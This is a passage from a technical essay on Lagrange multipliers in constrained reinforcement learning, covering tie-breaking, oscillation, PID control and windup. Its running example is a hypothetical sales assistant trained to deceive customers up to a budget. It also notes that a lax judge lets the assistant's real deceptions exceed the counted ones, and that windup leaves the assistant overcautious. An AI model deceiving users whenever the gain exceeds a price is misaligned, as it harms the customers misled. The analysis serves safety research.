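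Zhao and colleagues' system can also run with multipliers that an operator sets and can change without retraining the network. It adds or removes a fact only if the edit's estimated usefulness is greater than λ times its cost, so here the multiplier is part of the decision. In *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023), the multiplier was fixed during training and adjusted during testing, which reduced violations. The value used in training would have been a poor guide to how the robot behaved in testing.

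A multiplier inside a deployed policy may not be a price in reward at all. Kwon and colleagues use λ to adjust the probabilities that their trained network gives to each action (and update it between runs):

new probability ∝ original probability × exp(−λ × predicted cost).

Raising λ by 1 makes an action about 2.7 times less likely relative to another whose predicted cost is one unit lower. Unlike LARA's formula, this one leaves out reward, so this λ weighs cost against closeness to the original policy. The predicted cost covers only the next step, so raising λ may not lower the actual cost of a whole run, as Kwon and colleagues point out.

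### Testing a deployed assistant

To test whether the assistant still trades at a rate of 3, the company could vary the gain from deception and record when the assistant deceives. At that rate, it turns down a deception that gains 2 and accepts one that gains 4. It also turns down a gain of 4 that requires deceiving two customers, because deceiving both counts as a loss of 6. This last case distinguishes an exchange rate from a habit of lying whenever the gain is large.

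The test needs gains that didn't occur in training. In the sales example, the assistant saw only gains of 3, 0.5 and zero, and the best policy deceives half of the customers for whom the gain is 3. An assistant that has learned to deceive every second customer who asks about a refund does equally well in training. If the gain from those deceptions rises to 5, an assistant that trades at 3 will deceive all of these customers, while one with the refund habit will still deceive half. The assistant must also be able to tell what a deception would gain, or it can't respond to the change.

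λ also stops tracking conduct when the mix of cases changes. If refund conversations double from 10 to 20 in 100, an assistant that deceives half of those customers now deceives 10, twice the budget. The optimal multiplier is still 3, so it doesn't reflect the increase.

Lee and colleagues trained a robot to reach a series of goals among eight hazards, and chose λ using situations from training. With that λ, the robot's average cost was 12.4 when there were four hazards and 36.6 when there were twelve. When they instead chose λ using the situations the robot was currently meeting, the cost with twelve hazards fell to 33.2, and the reward with four hazards rose from 24.2 to 25.8. Even with this adjustment, the setting with twelve hazards remained much more dangerous than the one with four.

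Rare cases are a particular problem because a sample may miss them. *Everywhere Learning* points out that the effect of omitting a kind of case from the training sample depends on how likely the sample is to include it and on how much the constraint matters there. Tests can miss rare cases too. If a lie would earn a very high reward in one conversation in 100, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 37% chance of including none of them.

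### What can be said for the inference

A defender of the inference can accept that temptation, skill and case mix determine the price, but reply that its origin doesn't matter, since people's values also come from their circumstances. On this view, the assistant's behaviour after training is what matters, and a policy that maximises R − λC makes the same choices as an agent that regards each violation as a loss of λ.

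This reply is right about a fixed setting. If the units and the distribution of cases stay the same, and training has found the best policy, λ does predict which trades the assistant makes. It forgoes deceptions that gain less than λ and commits those that gain more. A higher λ also never leads to more violations. The same was true of LARA, and Lee and colleagues show that the result doesn't depend on LARA's drift penalty. They compare the best policy for a multiplier λ, with reward R₁ and cost C₁, to the best policy for a higher multiplier λ′, with reward R₂ and cost C₂. Each policy does at least as well as the other at its own multiplier:

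R₁ − λC₁ ≥ R₂ − λC₂,

R₂ − λ′C₂ ≥ R₁ − λ′C₁.

Adding these and cancelling the rewards leaves (λ′ − λ)(C₁ − C₂) ≥ 0, so C₂ can't be greater than C₁.

Real training comes fairly close to this prediction. In all eight robot tasks that Spoor and colleagues used, the smoothed average cost fell as the fixed multiplier rose. But results varied between random seeds, so the prediction is better for an average over many trained systems than for any one of them.

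The reply is weaker outside the fixed setting, where a claim about values would be most useful. For example, two assistants might be trained with a budget of 5, one where the most tempting deceptions gain 3 and one where they gain 6. In training, both deceive 5 customers in 100. If each has learned its multiplier as an exchange rate, a deception that gains 5 will tempt the first assistant but not the second, and the difference in λ reflects a real difference between them. If both have only learned which customers to deceive, they may treat that deception the same way, and the difference in λ would then describe only the markets they trained in.

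## Cases where no fixed price produces the required conduct

An exchange rate of 3 determines what the assistant does when a deception would gain more or less than 3, but not when it would gain exactly 3. With a budget of 5 deceptions per 100 conversations, the only deceptions in question are those that would gain exactly 3, so the optimal multiplier λ* is the correct exchange rate but doesn't determine what the assistant does.

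### A tie at the optimal price

At λ = 3, policy A, which deceives no one, scores 60. Policy B, which deceives 10 customers in 100, scores 90 − 3 × 10 = 60, and every mixture of the two also scores 60. The company needs the even mixture, which earns 75 with 5 deceptions, but the training objective scores it no higher than A or B. Changing the multiplier doesn't help, because A becomes the only best policy slightly above 3 and B becomes the only best policy slightly below it.

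The tie arises because the return–cost frontier is a straight line between budgets of 0 and 10. At a budget of exactly 10, where the frontier has a corner, any fixed multiplier between 0.5 and 3 makes B the only best policy. The tie also disappears if the gains from the tempting conversations differ slightly. If they ranged from 2.91 to 3.09 in steps of 0.02, the best policy at a multiplier of 3 would include exactly the 5 most profitable deceptions. But an error of 0.1 in the multiplier would change the number of deceptions to 0 or 10.

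In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that every optimal policy for the constrained problem also maximises the Lagrangian at λ*, but that a policy that maximises the Lagrangian may not be optimal. Because the duality gap is zero, an optimal policy's reward equals the highest Lagrangian that any policy reaches at λ*. An optimal policy also stays within the budget, so its Lagrangian is at least its reward and must therefore equal that maximum. Policies A and B also maximise the Lagrangian, but A earns 15 too little to be optimal and B breaks the budget.

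Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect such ties to be widespread. For any fixed λ, the task is an ordinary Markov decision process, which always has a deterministic optimal policy. Constrained problems often have only randomised solutions, and when they do, at least two policies must tie at λ*. The factory with a carbon limit and the engine-replacement problem both had only randomised solutions.

Market prices have a similar limit. *Walrasian prices* can give every buyer one of their favourite bundles while maximising total value, but *The Invisible Hand of Dynamic Market Pricing* (2015) points out that this works only if indifferent buyers coordinate how they break ties. In one of its examples, the only Walrasian price for an item is 1, which leaves both buyers indifferent, so both may decline to buy it. *Do Prices Coordinate Markets?* (2015) describes the opposite failure, a market where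 half the buyers would try to buy the same item if each broke ties at random.

### Dual ascent that never settles

Suppose the company trains the assistant by dual ascent with a step size of 0.1, starting from λ = 2.75, and the assistant adapts fully to each new multiplier.

| Update | λ | Score of A | Score of B | Policy learned | Deceptions relative to budget | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
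| 1 | 2.75 | 60 | 62.5 | B | 5 over | +0.5 |
| 2 | 3.25 | 60 | 57.5 | A | 5 under | −0.5 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 60 | 62.5 | B | 5 over | +0.5 |
| 4 | 3.25 | 60 | 57.5 | A | 5 under | −0.5 |

The cycle repeats until training stops. On average, λ is 3, the assistant deceives 5 customers in 100, and the reward is 75, all exactly right. But whenever the company stops training, it has either policy A or policy B, and neither is optimal.

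Delays and large steps can also make a multiplier oscillate, but smaller steps don't stop this cycle. With a step size of 0.01 and a starting value of 2.975, λ stays between 2.975 and 3.025, but the assistant still switches between 0 and 10 deceptions.

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, demonstrate the problem with two actions. The first earns a unit of reward and the second earns nothing, but the system has to choose the second at least 70% of the time. The optimal multiplier is 1, which makes the two actions equally good, so the multiplier doesn't determine the right split, which is 30% for the first action and 70% for the second. When they ran a standard method for 1,000 updates, the policy kept oscillating.

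The usual guarantees for such methods apply to a *mixture policy*, which picks at random among all the versions of the system saved during training. The sales company would keep A and B and could combine them in several ways.

| How the company combines A and B | Deceptions per 100 conversations |
|---|---|
| Picks one at random before each conversation | About 5 |
| Switches after every 100 conversations | 0, then 10, then 0, and so on |
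| Picks one at random before release and keeps it | Always 0 or always 10 |

The expected rate is 5 in all three cases. Lu and colleagues warn that such a guarantee holds only on average over the random choice, so the version a company releases may break the rule badly. Picking a version at random before each conversation avoids this, but the company then has to store every version, which is impractical for large networks. Li, Ju and Shroff raise the same concern about language models in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026).

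Another approach is to reward randomness itself. Lu and colleagues add a bonus equal to a small number τ times the policy's *entropy*, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the available actions. Each λ then has only one best policy. If the sales company applied this bonus to the choice between A and B, the best probability of choosing B would be

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(30 − 10λ)/τ),

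where 30 − 10λ is B's lead over A. With τ = 1 and λ = 3, p is one half, as a budget of 5 requires. A budget of 3 needs p = 0.3, which corresponds to λ of about 3.08. The multiplier now identifies a single policy that the company can release, though it is no longer exactly the price in reward. It also has to be accurate, because the assistant would deceive about 7.3 customers at λ = 2.9 and about 2.7 at λ = 3.1.

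Lu and colleagues prove that their method's final policy approaches the optimum, but the number of updates needed to guarantee an error of ε grows roughly as 1/ε^3.5, so halving the error can take about 11 times as many updates. Ding and colleagues' guarantee for an average over policies requires only 4 times as many. The proofs cover problems with finitely many states and actions and a simple class of larger policies, not the large neural networks used for language models.

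### The monitoring problem

In the sales example, λ* rules out policy C, but Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give an example in which the optimal multipliers don't rule out any policy. An agent moves between three places, R₀, R₁ and R₂. From R₀ it has to go to R₁ or R₂, and from either of those it can stay or return to R₀. It must spend at least a third of its time at each of R₁ and R₂, and it earns 1 unit of reward for each step at R₀.

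Under one optimal policy, the agent chooses between its two available moves with equal probability, and in the long run it spends a third of its time in each place.

Training with multipliers replaces the two requirements with extra rewards, λ₁ for each step at R₁ and λ₂ for each step at R₂. If both are below 1, the agent does best by returning to R₀ as often as it can, every second step. If either is above 1, it does best by staying forever in the place with the higher multiplier. At the optimal multipliers, λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, every step is worth 1 wherever the agent is, so every policy ties, including one that never leaves R₁. The dual problem gives the correct value for the best reward, one third, but doesn't identify a policy that earns it.

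The agent could meet both requirements exactly without randomness by repeating the sequence R₀, R₁, R₁, R₀, R₂, R₂. But it would have to remember where it had been, and an ordinary policy responds only to the current state.

### A multiplier that keeps changing after training

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues add the missing memory by making λ part of the state. The network trains on random values of λ, as in Lee and colleagues' method. In deployment, the network stays fixed while a program updates λ, which starts at zero, by dual ascent after each stretch of activity. As λ changes, the agent switches between the behaviours it has learned.

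They tested this on the monitoring problem for 1,000 stretches of 10 steps each. The agent's probability of staying at R₁ jumped between 0 and 1, so its behaviour was not optimal at any one time, but it spent an average of one third of its time there. In a larger test, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions of a square. All 100 runs, of 200,000 steps each, met all four requirements.

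The method comes with a guarantee. It assumes that some policy stays strictly within every budget, that costs are bounded, that the measured costs are correct on average, and that the network has learned a best policy for every λ. The long-run average cost then meets the budget with probability 1. The expected long-run reward falls short of the optimum by at most

ηB²/2,

where η is the step size and B is the largest possible difference between the cost and the budget. If the sales company let its assistant alternate between A and B in deployment, as in the run above, B would be 5 and η 0.1. The bound would be 1.25 per 100 conversations, and the actual loss would be zero.

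*State-Augmented Learning for Post-Deployment Adaptation of Coexisting O-RAN Applications* (Ko, Jeong and Hong, 2026) applies the idea to simulated mobile networks. Its system switches off cells to save energy, subject to a limit on the share of users who get poor service. One trained network with a changing multiplier saved about as much energy as three networks trained separately for different limits. The system shares the mobile network with a second program that balances traffic between cells. In each of 20 tested pairings of separately trained copies of the two programs, the share of badly served users stayed within half a percentage point of the target.

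A changing multiplier could also help the sales company when its mix of customers changes. If the number of tempting conversations doubles from 10 to 20 in 100, the assistant goes 15 deceptions over budget whenever λ is below 3. The update then keeps λ above 3 about three quarters of the time, and the average number of deceptions returns to 5 in 100. This works only if the company keeps detecting deceptions after release, because an undetected deception doesn't raise λ.

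### The multiplier as a memory

If λ starts at zero and never falls back to it, adding up the updates gives

λ = η × (total deceptions over budget so far).

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore interpret λ as a memory of how far the system has fallen short of its requirement. The formula also gives the number of violations needed to reach a given λ. With a step size of 0.01 and an update every 100 conversations, the sales assistant deceives 300 more customers than the budget allows before λ rises from 0 to 3. The assistant behaves like policy C for 200 conversations and like policy B for the next 5,000.

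The assistant never makes up for these 300 deceptions, because λ then stays close to 3. The guarantee still holds, since 300 becomes a negligible fraction of the conversations as their number grows. A step size of 0.1 would reduce the excess to 30 but loosen the bound on lost reward. Starting λ at 3 is a better solution, so knowing λ* is useful even though λ* doesn't determine the assistant's conduct.

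The company keeps to its budget over time, but because λ depends on past conduct, the assistant's honesty with each customer depends on what it told earlier ones. After too many deceptions, λ is above 3 and the next tempting customer gets an honest answer. After a run of honesty, λ is below 3 and the assistant deceives a customer in the same situation.

Good conduct can also allow more deception later. Suppose the assistant has 6,000 conversations in which lying gains nothing. With a step size of 0.01, λ falls from 3 to 0, although the assistant has resisted no temptation. When the tempting customers return, it can deceive 300 more of them than the budget allows before λ is back at 3. A longer quiet period would not increase this number, because λ can't go below zero.

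Choosing between A and B at random before each conversation removes the dependence on history. Every tempting customer then faces the same 50% chance of being deceived, which seems fairer than a risk that depends on when they call. But randomizing still gives the company no justification to offer the customers it deceives.

### Whether later restraint can make up for a violation

For some rules, strict conduct at one time plausibly makes up for lax conduct at another. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) studies buildings that share an electricity grid's capacity. The paper distinguishes safety limits, which must hold at every step, from average limits, which suit managing resources where brief spikes are acceptable.

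A duty to take no more than a fair share of a common resource could work in the same way. If a household draws too much water from a shared reservoir one week and less by the same amount the next, it has taken its fair share overall. This averaging is acceptable because the harm depends on the total, and because the neighbours affected by the excess also benefit from the later restraint. It would not be acceptable if the first week's use emptied the reservoir.

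Even a suitable average limit can lead to useless behaviour. In Amaya-Corredor and colleagues' simulation, buildings that did not communicate kept within the grid's capacity only by postponing their electricity demand indefinitely. Once neighbouring buildings shared their multipliers and moved them towards a common value, they met both the limit and the demand.

The case for averaging fails for deception. Being honest with one customer doesn't compensate another who was deceived, and the harm to the deceived customer doesn't depend on the total amount of deception. Harmful answers from a language model raise the same problem. When Peng and colleagues trained Llama 3.2-3B with Safe RLHF, its average harm score was −6.92, well within the limit of zero, but 23% of its answers were still unsafe according to the same scoring model. Their own method, which gives no credit for safe answers, reduced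 this to about 9%. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) also reports that average constraints made models more likely to refuse unsafe prompts, but the increase was less even across prompts than with a constraint on each prompt.

Peng and colleagues point out that the penalty weight in their method is not a Lagrange multiplier. It can only rise during training, so its final value reflects how many violations occurred along the way. They also argue that a strict rule applied to every answer is likely to fail Slater's condition. Such a rule may therefore have no exchange rate with reward.

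*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) proposes limiting how often failures occur. Its main experiments allowed at most 5% of safety examples to get worse by more than a set amount during further training. This prevents very safe answers from compensating for unsafe ones, but like the sales company's budget, the limit still permits some failures and doesn't specify who will suffer them.

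At the optimal multiplier, λ = 3, policy A and the mixture score equally on the training objective. A company that thinks it owes honesty to each customer can break the tie in favour of A, but it would give up 15 units of reward per 100 conversations.

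## Oscillation and windup of the multiplier in training

The choice between policy A and the mixture arises only if training brings λ to 3 and keeps it there. Dual ascent often fails to do this, even where λ* is unique and would produce the right conduct. Stooke and colleagues note that λ can drift away from λ* even if it starts there, because the policy adapts only partly between updates. Suppose the sales company starts λ at 3 with an assistant that behaves like policy C. The assistant commits 30 deceptions against a budget of 5 before the first update, which, with a step size of 0.1, raises λ to 5.5. This happens even though λ was already correct, because the assistant had not had time to respond to it.

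During training, λ may swing back and forth around λ*. It may also *wind up*, climbing to many times λ* while the assistant can't yet comply with the constraint and then taking a long time to come down.

### Why dual ascent oscillates

Dual ascent sets λ by adding up past excesses over the budget, a method control engineers call *integral control*. A heater under pure integral control would set its power by adding up how far the room had been below the target temperature at every earlier moment. Its power would peak just as the room reached the target, so the room would overheat.

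The sales assistant can overshoot in the same way. Let x be the number of deceptions per 100 conversations above the budget of 5 (negative if below), and suppose that one more deception gains 3 − kx, where k is how quickly the gain shrinks as deceptions become more common. Training increases deceptions when this gain is larger than λ and reduces them when it is smaller. If p is the speed at which the assistant adapts and t counts updates, then

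dx/dt = p(3 − kx − λ),

dλ/dt = ηx.

Here dx/dt is the rate at which x changes. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

d²x/dt² + pk dx/dt + pηx = 0.

The same equation describes a weight on a spring. The last term pulls the excess back towards zero. The middle term is friction, which slows the movement and comes entirely from k.

On the company's frontier, every deception between budgets of 0 and 10 gains 3, so k is zero and nothing damps the oscillation. With p = 0.4 and η = 0.1, training can follow x = 4 sin(0.2t) and λ = 3 − 2 cos(0.2t), which repeats about every 31 updates.

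| Update | Deceptions per 100 conversations | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5, rising | 1 (lowest) |
| 8 | 9 (highest) | 3, rising |
| 16 | 5, falling | 5 (highest) |
| 24 | 1 (lowest) | 3, falling |
| 31 | 5, rising | 1 (lowest) |

λ peaks a quarter of a cycle, or 90 degrees, after the deceptions do. If the company stops training at update 8, it has the correct price and an assistant that deceives 9 customers in 100. If it stops at update 16, the assistant deceives exactly 5, but λ is 5 instead of 3. Friction would make the stopping time matter less. If each further deception gained 0.5 less than the one before, the swings would halve about every 7 updates.

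Platt and Barr derived the general equation in 1988. Stooke and colleagues restate it, and for a policy with parameters θ it becomes

d²θ/dt² + A dθ/dt + η(C − d)∇C = 0, where A = λ∇²C − ∇²R.

The symbol ∇² stands for curvature, so friction again depends on how reward and cost curve. Platt and Barr proved that if A is positive definite, meaning there is friction in every direction, training settles on a solution that satisfies the constraint. It may still oscillate before it settles, with a frequency and settling time that depend on η. A neural network is not guaranteed to have friction in every direction.

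Stooke and colleagues saw oscillations or slow-settling overshoots in most of the Safety Gym tasks they tried. In one task, where a four-legged robot had to press buttons while avoiding hazards, the cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart.

With several rules, the oscillations interact. *Fischer-Burmeister-based Multiplier Dynamics in Inequality-Constrained Optimization* (2026) shows that the relative speeds of the multipliers on binding constraints affect the frequencies of the oscillations and how fast they die away. Speeding up the multiplier on privacy breaches may therefore change how the multiplier on deception settles.

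### Proportional and derivative terms

Stooke and colleagues add two terms to the integral one, which gives PID control (proportional, integral, derivative). After each batch of practice, the program measures the cost C and calculates

excess: Δ = C − d,

running total: I ← max(0, I + Δ),

latest rise: ∂ = max(0, C − previous C),

multiplier: λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂).

The three K's are *gains*, which set the strength of each term. K_I corresponds to the step size η, and if the other two gains are zero, the rule is ordinary dual ascent.

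Suppose K_P is 1, K_I is 0.1, K_D is 0.2 and the running total is 20. If deceptions rise from 12 to 15, the excess is 10, the total becomes 30 and the rise is 3, so λ = 10 + 3 + 0.6 = 13.6. If deceptions then drop to 5, the excess and the rise are both zero and λ falls at once to 3. Dual ascent would have set λ to 3 both times.

The proportional term supplies the friction that a straight frontier lacks. It adds K_P dx/dt to the rate at which λ changes, and the spring equation becomes

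d²x/dt² + p(k + K_P) dx/dt + pηx = 0.

With K_P = 1 and the earlier values of p and η, the oscillation disappears even though k is zero. But the proportional term can't replace the integral one. With K_P = 1, the proportional term alone would hold λ at 3 only while the assistant deceived 8 customers in 100, which is 3 over budget.

The derivative term responds to rising costs before they reach the budget. In the button task, it removed the overshoot that remained under the other two terms and slowed the rise of cost towards the limit. Stooke and colleagues caution that the derivative term may be prone to instability. It can also make λ positive while the system is well within its budget, so a positive λ under PID control doesn't mean the rule is binding.

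Once the cost settles at the budget, the proportional and derivative terms vanish, and λ can again be an exchange rate. Centorrino, Hoteit and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *SPPID*. Their controller can settle only where the policy and multipliers satisfy the first-order conditions for an optimum, and they prove that it converges to such a point for convex problems. Before it settles, λ combines an exchange rate with a correction, and the correction makes up most of the 13.6 in the sales example.

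### Reward lost to a fast multiplier

Raising the step size is a simpler way to reduce violations. In the frictionless spring equation, quadrupling the step size halves both the length of each cycle and the swing in deceptions, provided λ starts the same distance from 3. The size of the swing in λ doesn't change.

Stooke and colleagues found a similar pattern when a four-legged robot had to reach goals among hazards. As they increased K_I, the oscillations in cost became shorter and smaller and eventually disappeared, but the robot's returns fell.

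To find out why, they compared three settings on the button task: a moderate K_I of 0.001, the same K_I with a proportional term, and a fast K_I of 0.1 without that term. The fast setting controlled the cost well, but the effective weight u kept jumping between values near 0, where the rule has almost no effect on training, and values near 1, where the reward has almost none. They attribute the lower returns to these jumps. With the proportional term, u stayed fairly steady, and the robot could learn from its reward at every update.

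A rule can therefore have a reasonable average weight even if training never balances it against reward. The sales assistant would alternate between practicing how to sell by any means and how to avoid deception by any means, with little practice at selling honestly.

The proportional term also made the results less sensitive to step size. Across four tasks, it reduced total violations during training for every K_I below 0.1. Above that, the integral term dominated and the advantage disappeared.

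### Updates that anticipate the next violation

Small steps only approximate continuous change, and the error can make oscillation worse. Li and colleagues give a simple example in which the program updates the policy and λ simultaneously, each from the other's old value, and the swings grow without limit. In the sales example with no friction, the swings would grow by about 2% per update and almost double with each cycle, until the assistant reached 0 or 10 deceptions.

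Their remedy for language models is an *optimistic* update, which uses a forecast of the next step. If gₜ is the latest excess over the budget, the program replaces it in the update of the multiplier with

2gₜ − gₜ₋₁ = gₜ + (gₜ − gₜ₋₁).

If the excess has just fallen from 10 to 6, the update uses 2, so the multiplier still rises but more slowly. Over many updates, the bracketed changes add up to the current excess minus the first one. The optimistic update is therefore integral control with a proportional term whose gain equals the step size. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024) derives this connection in general. It also argues that popular techniques for ordinary minimisation can worsen oscillation and overshoot, so what works for the policy may not work for λ.

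Li and colleagues prove *last-iterate convergence*, meaning that the final policy and the final λ approach the optimum, not just their averages over training. The bound on the combined error of the policy and λ shrinks by a constant factor with every update. The proof assumes that some policy stays strictly within every budget, that scores are bounded, and that the starting model gives every possible answer some minimum probability. It also assumes exact calculations with the probabilities of whole answers. For a neural network, they prove only that the final policy and λ end up within some distance of the optimum, which depends on the errors in estimating each update.

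They illustrate the result with a two-action problem like Lu and colleagues', but add a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Each λ then has a single best policy, so ties between policies can't cause any oscillation. With step sizes of 0.6, the optimistic updates converged but the standard ones did not.

They then trained a language model with 7 billion parameters, using Safe RLHF's scoring models. They set the multiplier's step size to 0.5, more than ten times the largest that Dai and colleagues used for Safe RLHF, to make the standard method unstable. The optimistic method met the safety constraint with competitive reward, and the standard method ended up less safe. This is good evidence that optimism protects against a badly chosen step size, but it doesn't show any advantage at a well-chosen one. The theorem also doesn't quite cover the experiment, because only the multiplier's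 update was optimistic. In addition, they judged the results with the same scoring models they had used in training.

*Predictive Lagrangian Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes another controller, which forecasts how the next 20 policy updates would change the violations under different sequences of multipliers. It picks the sequence that minimizes the predicted violations plus a small penalty on large multipliers, applies only the first value, and then forecasts again. On two small control tasks, the set of starting positions from which the system stayed safe was up to 7.2% larger than with PID control. The proof that this method finds the optimum requires strongly convex functions, which neural networks generally don't provide. Because the controller chooses λ for its predicted effect on violations, λ during training may be well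 above the exchange rate between the constraint and reward.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines two ideas from active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). An *observer* continuously estimates how everything other than λ, such as noise and changes in the policy, affects the cost, and the controller compensates for those effects. The controller also tightens the budget gradually. If the sales assistant starts at 30 deceptions and the tightening speed is 0.1, the temporary budget is about 23 after 10 updates, 15 after 20 and 7 after 40, approaching the final budget of 5.

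They prove that this controller lags less than integral control if the observer is fast enough. The speed required depends on how sharply the cost can react to changes in training, which an engineer would have to guess for a large network. In their tests, the method cut the rate of violations by up to 74% and their size by up to 89%. The temporary budget is deliberately lax early in training, so a large early excess no longer makes λ rise sharply, but for a while the assistant faces little pressure to do better than that budget allows.

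### Windup when the assistant can't yet comply

Suppose the assistant knows so little about the products at first that it invents details in 30 of every 100 conversations, whatever the penalty. The judge model counts each of these conversations as a deception. After 40 updates, the assistant has learned enough to be fully honest. The budget is 5, the step size is 0.1 and λ starts at 0.

In each of the first 40 updates, the measured excess is 25 and λ rises by 2.5, so λ reaches 100. The assistant then stops deceiving anyone, because λ is far above 3. It is now 5 under budget, so λ falls by 0.5 per update and takes 97/0.5 = 194 updates to return to 3.

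| Update | Deceptions per 100 conversations | λ | Effective weight u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 2.5 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 30 | 50 | 0.98 |
| 40 | 30 | 100 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0 | 70 | 0.99 |
| 200 | 0 | 20 | 0.95 |
| 234 | 0 | 3 | 0.75 |

During the 194 updates, the assistant earns 60 per 100 conversations instead of the 75 that the budget allows. The rule carries far more weight than the budget requires, only because the assistant used to be incompetent. The average over all 234 updates is 5.1 deceptions per 100 conversations, almost exactly the budget, although the assistant never deceived at close to that rate.

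A different step size doesn't help much. The assistant has accumulated 1,000 deceptions over budget, and each update can offset only 5. With a step size of 1, the assistant stays overcautious for about 200 updates, and with 0.01 it does so for 140. With 0.001, it is too lax instead. λ is only 1 when the assistant becomes able to comply, so it behaves like policy B, deceiving 10 customers in 100, for another 400 updates before λ reaches 3.

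Stricter budgets make windup worse, because violations can exceed a budget by a lot but can't fall below it by more than the budget itself. With a budget of 1, λ would climb to 116 and fall by only 0.1 per update, so it would take 1,130 updates to return to 3. With a budget of zero, it would never come down. Early failures are therefore most likely to inflate the multipliers for the rules that a company takes most seriously.

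Windup can also start a new round of oscillation. *Controlled Text Generation as Continuous Optimization with Multiple Constraints* (2021) describes this cycle in a method that adjusts a text step by step to meet certain constraints. When the text first meets a constraint, the multiplier is still large and pushes the text further than necessary. The multiplier takes many steps to reach zero, after which the constraint has no effect until the text violates it again. A damping term reduces the cycling by lowering the penalty quickly once the text meets the constraint.

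### Caps, floors and leaks

A cap on λ limits windup. With a cap of 16, twice the crude upper bound on λ* for a budget of 5, λ would need only 26 updates to return to 3.

Under PID control, λ and the running total are separate quantities, so the cap has to apply to both. If the program limits only λ, the total keeps growing. *Optimal PID and Antiwindup Control Design as a Reinforcement Learning Problem* (2020) explains that a controller stuck at its limit stops responding to its measurements while its integral keeps accumulating error. In the sales example, a cap of 50 on λ alone would save no time. λ would stay at 50 for 100 updates while the total came down, then take another 94 updates to reach 3. One of the oldest remedies, *back-calculation*, takes the difference between the value the controller calculated and the value it could apply, and feeds that difference back into the controller.

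Hou, Chen and Rui (2026), in *BCPPO*, use a simpler safeguard. Their program caps λ at 50 and stops adding to its running total of errors whenever λ is at a limit and the latest error would push it further. They trained simulated robots on three tasks with and without the safeguard and measured the average cost in the worst 5% of test runs. This cost was higher without the safeguard in all three tasks, and in one it rose from 0.414 to 0.668. The results of the five random seeds overlapped, so Hou and colleagues don't call the difference significant. Their controller adds its integral term to the previous λ at every update, which in effect sums past errors twice. This makes it more prone to windup than ordinary PID control, so the safeguard may matter less in other controllers.

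The floor at zero prevents windup in the other direction. Without it, 200 updates with no deceptions would take λ from 0 to −100, and the assistant could then deceive 30 customers in 100 for 40 updates before the rule had any weight. As with the cap, the internal total must be limited as well as λ. Centorrino and colleagues' controller does this by shrinking the total back towards zero whenever λ is at the floor.

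Another option is to let the total forget. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, observe that the integral grows rapidly when the budget is tight and the first policy is unsafe. They replace the total with a weighted average of past excesses:

I ← I + w(Δ − I), with w between 0 and 1.

With w = 0.1 and λ equal to this average, the 40 bad updates would raise λ to only about 25, and it would be back at 3 after 13 more updates. But the average goes to zero when the excess does, so λ can stay at 3 only if the assistant remains 3 over budget. The rule would therefore permanently permit 8 deceptions instead of 5.

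### Impossible budgets and biased counts

If no policy can meet the budget, λ never comes down. Suppose the judge model wrongly flags 6 honest conversations in every 100. With a budget of 5, even a perfectly honest assistant is 1 over, and λ rises by at least 0.1 per update. After 1,000 updates it is at least 100, and after 2,000 at least 200, so the final λ mostly reflects how long the company kept training. The extra weight can't make the assistant more honest, but it steadily reduces the share of the training objective that goes to learning to sell.

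Smaller biases are harder to notice. If the judge misses half of all deceptions, dual ascent can settle with 5 counted deceptions and 10 real ones, and the error can't be seen from λ. Random errors tend to cancel out in the running total, but a constant bias doesn't, because integral control removes the measured excess, not the real one. Even random errors don't cancel when λ is at its floor of zero, because a count that is too high can raise λ but one that is too low can't reduce it. An unused budget can therefore have a small positive multiplier.

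Errors in predicting costs can make a policy overcautious even when λ is low. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, trained simulated robots on recorded data, then by trial and error. The recorded data contained few violations, and the first stage of training raised the predicted cost of unfamiliar actions. In a task called BallCircle, with a cost limit of 20, a robot that kept these predictions had a cost of 0 and a reward of 54.7 after 100 further updates. With corrected predictions, the cost was 19.2 and the reward 580.3. Both robots used the same method for setting λ, so the overcaution came from the predictions.

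### Multipliers inherited from earlier training

Chen and colleagues also show how strongly λ can depend on the way a system learned. On BallCircle, one algorithm that learned from recorded data ended with a multiplier of about 1,500. When a different algorithm continued the training by trial and error, a multiplier of about 0.65 was enough. The task was the same, so this more than 2,000-fold difference can't come from how much reward a system has to give up there to be safe. Chen and colleagues don't establish how much of the difference comes from windup and how much from the algorithms' different objectives.

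If the engineers had carried over the λ of 1,500, the robot would have had little reason to explore for reward. When λ started at zero, the robot broke the limit badly before λ rose enough to restrain it. Ordinary dual ascent kept the cost under control with a starting value of 0.65, which was found by trial.

Because nobody can predict this value reliably, Chen and colleagues use PID control with gains that change during training. The proportional and integral gains rise when the recent average cost is over the limit and fall when it is under. With fixed gains, the cost averaged close to the limit but often went well over it. The adaptive version kept the cost steadier, with the same settings for every task.

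### The final multiplier and the final policy

Very different multipliers can train the same assistant, as 100, 70 and 20 do in the windup example. Nearly equal multipliers can also occur with different behavior, since λ is close to 3 both after the first update, when the assistant deceives 30 customers in 100, and after update 234, when it deceives none.

Averaging λ over time helps with oscillation but not with windup. The average is 3, the correct value, over a full cycle of the frictionless oscillation, but about 51 over the 234 updates of the windup example.

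Extreme multipliers during training may also affect a real network's final policy, because a policy trained mostly at an effective constraint weight of 0.99 has had little chance to learn from reward. The clearest evidence is Stooke and colleagues' fast multiplier, which made λ erratic and lowered the robot's long-term returns.

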